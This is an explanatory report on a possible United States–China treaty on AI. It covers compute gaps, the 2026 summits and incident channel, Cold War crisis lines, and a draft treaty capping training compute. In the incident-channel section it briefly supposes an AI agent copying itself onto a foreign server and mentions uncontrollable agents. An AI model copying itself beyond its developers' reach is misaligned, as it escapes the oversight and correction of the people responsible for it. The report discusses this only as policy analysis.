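# A United States–China treaty on responsible AI development: prospects, obstacles and the role of mediating powers

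## The two AI powers and the terms of the debate

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), but no treaty between them governs how either develops it. In 2026 their presidents opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither step is legally binding or limits what a company or an army may build. A treaty on responsible AI development would place legal duties on both states, such as testing certain systems before release or keeping certain military uses under human control. Its prospects depend in part on how companies build the technology, how far apart the two countries are, and who in each capital has a say.

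### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind the frontier.

Building an AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which specialised chips do much faster than ordinary processors. People call this processing power compute and measure it in operations, chips or electric power. Stanford HAI (2026), the university institute behind the yearly AI Index, put the world's stock of compute at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the total. A single foundry in Taiwan makes most of the chips in AI data centres, which are buildings that house tens or hundreds of thousands of chips with industrial-scale power and cooling.

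Training takes place there. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In pre-training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing, and a program adjusts the numbers after each batch of errors. In post-training, the developer rewards good answers and working code until the model follows instructions, reasons through problems and declines some requests.

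More compute generally makes for a better model, but the amount needed to reach a given level of capability keeps changing. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a figure the group labels speculative. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, is 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as much. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's index of general capability, which suggests that a developer can match a five-month-old model with far less compute.

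Developers test a model before they release it, and often during training. They look for abilities they want and for some they fear, such as finding flaws in other people's software or helping someone make a biological weapon. Tests can more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

Developers release models in two main ways. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or rented machines and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify them. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published. "Open source" is a stricter term that also requires the training data and code, as Lambert explains in *Open Language Models* (2026). Hardly any leading developer goes that far. Mozilla's *The State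 of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that gave a full account of its data.

Giving away a costly model can make commercial sense. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Once Moonshot published the weights, other organisations could run the model on their own computers.

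Few companies do any of this, mainly because it costs so much. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The best-known developers lease their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. China also has large cloud companies, a chipmaker in Huawei, and several developers not far behind the American ones. No other country comes close to the United States or China.

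### Where the two countries stand

At the end of 2026, the leading American models are closed, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the Chinese models are some months behind. The estimated lag depends on which models one compares. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capability index, which combines many tests, came from the United States from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four and at one point by fourteen. Epoch also compared open-weight with closed models for the first five months of 2026 and found an average lag of four months.

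The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different index. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached its score to 3 December. The lag was 93 days for the open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo.

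Each of these numbers compares different sets of models, so they are not evidence that the lag fell from seven months to three. Raschka's lag also grows by a day every day until someone publishes better weights; it was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These lags exclude models that the laboratories have built but not released, so the true gap may be wider.

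Some accounts put the two countries almost level. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business outlet, reported from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the performance gap between their top models had largely closed, to 2.7%. That is compatible with a lag of months, because a small difference in score can take a while to make up when models are bunched near the top of a test.

The split between open Chinese and closed American models has exceptions. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and OpenAI has published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b.

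Compute separates the two countries much more widely than test scores do, as the figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* make plain.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute by destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Share of AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (the five largest owners alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
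| AI revenue of leading developers (OpenAI and Anthropic together = 100) | 100 | about 10 (six companies) | Epoch AI |
| Models counted in Stanford's 2026 AI Index | 50 | 30 | Caixin Global |

One compute row shows where the chips went and the other estimates who owns them, leaving out chips smuggled into China. Both show the United States ahead. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. American export controls, which restrict foreign sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools, account for part of the gap.

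China's models are close to American ones in capability, but China is far behind in the means to build and run them. An American negotiator can see this gap as a lead worth protecting, while a Chinese negotiator can see it as a handicap that a treaty might preserve.

### Who has a say

The White House sets American AI policy. Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, heads its Office of Science and Technology Policy. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post in which Kratsios welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

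The Treasury handles AI diplomacy because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent runs the trade negotiations from which the AI dialogue grew, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains. The Commerce Department administers export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which has the government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI evaluate their systems, but CAISI cannot block a release. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Congress writes the statutes and controls funding, and the Senate votes on treaties.

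In China, final authority rests with Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the state. The Foreign Ministry represents the country in international AI talks, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the bodies that manage AI at home. For AI companies, the most important of these bodies is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, data security and algorithms. Companies must register with it to offer a generative AI service. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. Vice Premier He Lifeng oversees trade negotiations with the United States, which makes him the natural counterpart to Bessent.

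CAISI has no direct Chinese counterpart. The closest body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Several of its members test models, but the association itself does not. Overlapping mandates complicate matters in both Washington and Beijing.

The companies hold the models and most of the expertise, so they matter as much as the ministries. In the United States the main developers are OpenAI (maker of GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). Their Chinese rivals include Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM).

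### "Super intelligence" and superintelligence

The US government recently made the vocabulary harder to follow. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the same day. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines SI as whatever existing law already counts as AI. That is roughly any machine-based system, such as an email spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people give it.

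Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans across nearly all cognitive work, a definition that excludes narrow tools such as spam filters. The longer name, artificial superintelligence (ASI), avoids confusion with other uses of the word.

The difference matters for diplomacy. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, China also agreed to the new term. The talks are now officially called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". They are about AI in general, and Chinese texts say "AI", but a reader could easily take the official name to mean that the talks are about machines more intelligent than humans.

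American usage is not settled either. Giella found both terms on federal websites, sometimes on the same page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicts that Congress will do the same unless it means a model near or past true superintelligence. Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

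Any treaty that uses the word "superintelligence" will have to define it. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would forbid a kind of system that does not yet exist if the word is used in the researchers' sense, but it would outlaw spam filters under the executive order's definition.

### Three kinds of agreement

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding in international law, whatever its title. A "memorandum" can be a treaty if the parties intend it to be binding. American lawyers often reserve the word "treaty" for agreements that go to the Senate, but there is no such distinction in international law.

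A political commitment is a promise between governments that has no legal force, such as one made in a joint statement or recorded in a summit readout. A government that breaks one may lose credibility but violates no legal duty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made such a commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. Hotlines and advance notice of military exercises are the classic examples, and the incident channel of September 2026 is the same kind of measure.

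A first US–China treaty on AI could be quite narrow, because states decide separately what an agreement requires and how firmly it binds them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 included advance notice of large military manoeuvres, but the signatories deliberately kept it from being a treaty, even though thirty-five states had signed it at the highest level. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union made a similarly modest measure, advance notice of long-range missile launches, legally binding.

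Specialists do not expect even that soon. Before the September summit, Asia Society predicted that a process of at least one to two years would produce a layered set of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, rather than a single arms-control treaty. Could the two states nevertheless bind themselves, and on what? Could a third party, such as India, the European Union or the United Nations, help them do so?

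## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Since 2024, the United States and China have made agreements on AI only through announcements. In 2026, each side also published its own readouts, or summaries, of what the leaders had agreed, and these do not always match.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials from the two governments held their first formal meeting on the subject in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

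The delegations were badly matched. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

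The United States and China held the first meeting of their intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024. According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese delegates wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and they objected to American "restrictions and repression" in the field. China-US Focus reported that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens it to "setting up the table". The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

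Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024 by affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the clearest political commitment the two countries have made on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control of the launch decision, so the diplomats had to negotiate only when and where to announce the commitment.

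The Lima commitment covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but not the steps that lead to it. If a faulty AI system reported incoming missiles and a president, with minutes to decide, believed the report and fired back, neither country would have broken the commitment. A human would have made the decision, even though the AI's false warning largely caused it.

### Three summits in 2026

After Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models out of the hands of non-state actors. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave a looser account, saying the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

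The leaders also adopted "strategic stability" as a new label for their relationship. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based it on "fairness and reciprocity". Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two readouts and concluded that the sides meant different things by stability, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. By September Chinese officials were describing the relationship as one of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", adding their own term to the two American ones.

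The AI dialogue took four months to get started. In early September Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing talks on AI safety, with Bessent leading for the United States. These would be the first formal bilateral talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office. 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), a Chinese-language news item, covers the Reuters report and the Foreign Ministry's response, which was only that the two sides were in communication about AI.

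Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before the Washington summit. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each government could notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues".

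During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two sides agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the Chinese readout, cited in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The reporting channel and the memorandum are both confidence-building measures. Whether the memorandum will be legally binding depends on its wording, which neither side has released.

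Trump did not want more than this. On 24 September he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He also said, "Our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026).

Eight weeks later, Trump had come to accept some kind of guardrails. He and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI. He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. Because the guardrails are undefined, neither government has anything to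 comply with, and the agreement is a political commitment in form only.

The next day, Bessent described a firmer understanding, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, shows that he also put the understanding in two other ways, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

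The version covering "any military decisions" would require a human to take part when a drone selects and attacks a single truck, while the narrower versions would not, because such an attack is not the launch of a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in Lima. An officer who approves a machine's list of three hundred targets in ten minutes is involved, but can hardly be said to control the choice. Because armies already use AI to recommend targets, a binding text would have to define the human role exactly.

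### Where the two accounts differ

The table sets the American account of each step in 2026 beside the Chinese one.

| Step | American account | Chinese account | Kind of step | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" on best practices, aimed at non-state actors | A dialogue between governments | Dialogue | MacCarthy and Schonander; Xinhua |
| Washington, September: talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange "by November" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange "in November" | Dialogue | ChinaTechNews |
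| Washington, September: channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | Confidence-building measure | ChinaTechNews |
| Shenzhen, November: guardrails | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | No mention | Political commitment without content | BigGo Finance; Xinhua |
| Shenzhen, November: military | Humans involved in military decisions | AI to remain under human control; no mention of the military | Political commitment on one side's account | AsiaOne; Xinhua |

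The September texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, have almost the same wording except for the name of the technology. Officials evidently agreed on a common draft, and each government then inserted its own term.

Chinese usage since September does not support the White House's claim that Beijing also adopted the term "super intelligence". In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Shenzhen meeting, Xi refers to "artificial intelligence" throughout (杨 and 王, 2026). "Super intelligence" appears once, in a paraphrase of Trump, who wanted more cooperation on "agricultural products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua's English version omits that sentence. Beijing seems to treat the term as Trump's own, translating it when he uses it.

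Beijing has apparently not confirmed the military understanding in its own words. In Xinhua's readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This was a recommendation about AI in general. The only agreement the readout records is that the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship.

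Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied the understanding. Xi's principle is broad enough to cover military decisions, though, and China accepted the narrower nuclear version in 2024. Chinese officials may have thought the point too obvious to record, or Bessent may have made a loose conversation sound like a firmer commitment. In either case, an American diplomat who wanted to hold Beijing to the understanding could cite only an American source.

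The two governments also differ on where the dialogue should lead. Bessent presents the talks as a way to manage shared dangers, and the White House rejects global governance of AI outright. Guo told reporters on 28 September that dialogue with Washington was an "important pathway" for global AI, and in the same answer called for a central UN role in "a fairer and more equitable global AI governance system" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). China had made the same request in Geneva two years earlier.

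### What is in working order

Neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible department without naming it, according to the Chinese financial news item *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from 华尔街见闻.

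The two sides may have counted the Shenzhen summit itself as part of the dialogue. Bessent had said on 10 November that the meeting there would advance it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange needs people who run the tests, so a conversation between two presidents is a poor substitute. If technical officials did meet in November, they did so without publicity.

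There is no public sign that the incident channel is working either. Bessent has said each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not show who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

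It is also unclear what should set off an alert. If an American company found that one of its AI agents had copied itself onto a server in Shanghai, a warning would clearly be justified, because the incident is serious and involves the company's own model. Other cases are harder to judge. Criminals in a third country could download a Chinese open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and use it to attack an American hospital. Chinese officials might not know about the attack, and might not regard the altered model as theirs. Or a laboratory might find during testing that its unreleased model can break into a widely used operating system. No harm would have occurred yet, and a warning would reveal to a rival what the model can do.

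Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body to settle such matters beforehand. It would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review each incident afterwards. Officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would staff its military and civilian subgroups. Washington and Beijing have publicly agreed only that there should be a channel. Bessent has named protocols for dealing with uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject for later talks, which suggests that none exist now.

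Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had thinned out the G20 agenda and that sources saw the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet. After Shenzhen, Reuters listed tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs out in January, as unfinished business. Neither government seems to have announced any plans on AI for Miami.

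### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, which she defines as non-binding, rather than arms control. They do not limit what either country may invent or alter the balance of AI power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. Such measures suit two governments that are competing hard but share some fears. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned of strategic miscalculation and escalating conflicts.

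She is right about the steps taken so far, because nothing agreed in 2026 would have stopped any company from training any model. But the Cold War examples show that confidence-building measures can be much stronger than these.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the most famous case. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy. The two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 that specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the teletype machines. The line opened 71 days later, on 30 August. The same interval after Xi left Washington in September 2026 ends on 5 December, and no one has announced that the AI channel is open. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 1963 negotiators had done months of work before they signed, and the AI channel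 has no comparable document to sign.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to investigate. Otherwise Soviet commanders might have seen the aircraft and concluded that the United States was joining the war.

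The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet warships behaved around each other, without limiting the size or weaponry of either fleet. The two navies had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 some of their ships collided in the Sea of Japan. The agreement forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and it required commanders to signal what they were about to do. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had damaged relations in almost every other area.

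Both of these agreements bound the two states in international law, and neither needed a Senate vote. So Lonergan's description of confidence-building measures as non-binding fits the 2026 steps but not their best-known predecessors. Washington and Beijing could turn the incident channel into a short treaty without accepting limits on how powerful their models may be. They could also follow the 1972 agreement and forbid certain conduct while leaving the technology unrestricted.

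### When nobody answers

The United States has a worse record of crisis communication with China than it had with the Soviet Union. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The two countries had set up a hotline between their leaders and a maritime safety agreement in 1998, but American diplomats telephoned Chinese officials for hours without an answer. China held the crew for eleven days.

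In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over a line the two defence ministries had set up for such moments. Beijing refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. China had already suspended several military channels in August 2022, including the maritime safety talks, to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

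The equipment worked in both cases. In 2001 Chinese officials seem to have been unwilling to speak before their leaders had settled on a position, and in 2023 they refused the call to send a message. Washington tends to regard a crisis line as most useful when relations are bad, while Beijing has tended to see good relations as a condition for talking. Beijing has also tended to suspect that safety arrangements let American ships and aircraft come closer to its coast.

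Chinese officers do sometimes answer American calls. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, reached his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and again in January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Milley was offering reassurance, whereas in 2001 and 2023 each side was blaming the other.

If that pattern holds, the AI channel should work better for warnings than for accusations. A warning such as "one of our systems is out of control and may reach your networks" resembles Milley's calls or Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, in that the sender wants to be believed and the recipient badly wants to know. Chinese officials might well leave an accusation such as "your model is attacking our power grid" unanswered while they worked out what to say. Incidents that prompt accusations may also be more dangerous. A Chinese scholar quoted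 by AI Safety in China warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the 1998 maritime agreement. They argue, fairly, that it shows Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular and the scope is narrow. But the agreement was already in force in 2001, when no one answered the phone, and it was among the channels China suspended in 2022. With regular meetings, the people on each end of the line would at least know each other, but a political leader could still order them not to talk.

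### Exchanging practices or negotiating limits

In July, before the two governments had agreed on the incident channel, MacCarthy and Schonander argued for keeping the talks modest. They proposed that technical officials meet often to tell each other how they test models and what they do about the dangers they find. The officials would begin with a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could bring down critical infrastructure. The governments would not negotiate or trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, and they advise against aiming for a binding treaty or "even shared norms".

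Their main reason is that the two governments trust each other too little for anything more. If the United States used safety talks to press China to restrict its open-weight models, Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back a competitor. They also recommend keeping chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. The Geneva talks support their point about who should attend, and the problem persists. They relay a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, to the first round. Cai has the authority to commit his government but no known expertise in testing AI models.

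Some Chinese experts have similar expectations. The scholar in AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps such as technical exchanges on evaluating models, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents.

Two American analysts, whose views MacCarthy and Schonander dispute, want the dialogue to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on China's AI development and would accept "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" in return. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the dialogue could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and autonomous military escalation, though he does not expect arms control.

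MacCarthy and Schonander replied that Triolo's mechanism was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Ten weeks later, the presidents agreed to a bare outline of such a mechanism. This partly supported Triolo's position, but they set no red lines and may not have connected the communication line.

An exchange of practices can spread only those precautions that a government would be willing to take alone. The nuclear commitment of 2024 was easy to make because neither military wanted a machine to decide on a launch. Better testing may also be such a precaution, because a developer that learns how to detect a dangerous flaw benefits whatever its rivals do. But a government that by itself delays a profitable model or keeps a useful weapon out of service gives up the benefits and may hand its rival an advantage, so it has reason to do so only if the other does the same. Talks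 that rule out bargaining cannot produce that kind of restraint.

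## What a treaty would oblige each side to do

A treaty could make each side's restraint depend on the other's, but only if it spelled out what each must do or stop doing, which the phrase "responsible development" does not. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the two governments may attach different meanings to the same words. When Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable", he might have meant AI that protects its users, or AI that protects China's own technology and national security from foreign threats. A model that ran entirely on Chinese chips would be free of foreign control, but it would still be unsafe if it gave bomb-making advice to anyone who asked.

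Negotiators would have to choose among specific duties, ranging from promises that both sides already seem to keep to a worldwide halt in the most advanced research.

### From modest duties to a halt

The easiest duty to accept is the one Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A treaty to that effect would probably not change what either military does now, but it would bind later presidents. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao suggests bringing in Britain, France and Russia and extending the principle to other strategic systems with a strong deterrent effect, though he doesn't specify which. He calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications "unrealistic" and would rather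 go through the decision process step by step and agree on where to draw the red lines.

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, doubts that the principle will spread beyond nuclear weapons. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes them as "likely a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military capability. Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. This is only weak evidence against McGuire's view, because Beijing has not confirmed the agreement and a promise merely to keep humans involved would constrain an army very little.

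A duty to report incidents would require companies to tell their own government quickly when something goes wrong, and that government to tell its rival. The September texts provide for a channel but no such duty. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes the channel as little more than an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical body behind it. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that governments add AI incidents to their existing hotlines and reconsider what notice they give of exercises involving autonomous systems. It argues that many of these steps do not need a comprehensive treaty.

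To keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs, companies would have to act before anything went wrong by screening users, protecting model weights from theft and perhaps keeping some weights unpublished. McGuire expects little from Beijing but accepts that both countries have an interest in this, since a biological weapon made with an AI model's help could threaten either of them. Paul Triolo's proposed red lines, which MacCarthy and Schonander quote, include biosecurity and the use of AI by non-state actors.

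Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and a second group of people who take part in unofficial expert talks on AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Four topics scored best overall: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The former officials were much less hopeful than the second group. They gave a better than even chance of productive talks to only two topics, which were nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The poll was small and drew largely on Kimmel's own contacts. It also asked about useful talks, which are easier to achieve than a treaty.

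Testing before release is already common among the leading American developers, but it is voluntary. A treaty could make it compulsory and have both countries use the same tests. MacCarthy and Schonander want officials to compare testing methods without any such commitment. A duty to test would change little by itself, because a developer could still release a model after an alarming result. The treaty would also need to set a standard that models must meet before release.

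Limits on training, or on the use of AI to do AI research, would slow development itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the plan relies on a treaty that slows the race but lets research on controlling AI continue. Rodriguez and Cox list a smaller first step, which would require a company to use 80% of its compute to serve customers and limit research and development to the other 20%. They report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

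The most demanding duty is to halt all work towards artificial superintelligence. Its advocates have also produced the most detailed treaty text.

### The fullest draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and describe their numbers as best guesses.

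The draft treaty is open to all states, but the United States and China would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body under a director-general would handle daily business, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

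The main limits depend on quantities that a negotiator can write down.

| What the draft measures | Threshold | Duty above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train a model | 10²² | Report the run beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Operations used to train a model | 10²⁴ | Do not train |
| Operations used to train an existing model further | 10²³ | Do not train |
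| Size of a chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Declare it within 120 days and keep it in a monitored facility |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is low. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about four times that many operations, and Grok 4 about five hundred times. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a successor on that scale. The draft allows exceptions for work such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology.

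The cluster threshold, which follows from the limits on training, is lower still. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and make up roughly a millionth of the world's stock of AI compute. Running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision format, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, an undeclared cluster of this size could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in a week, but would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ of a forbidden model, so its owner would struggle to train one. The draft also forbids splitting a large cluster into small ones to avoid the rule.

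These limits would weaken over time without controls on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years and fit under the ceiling. The gap between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 suggests the decline may be even faster.

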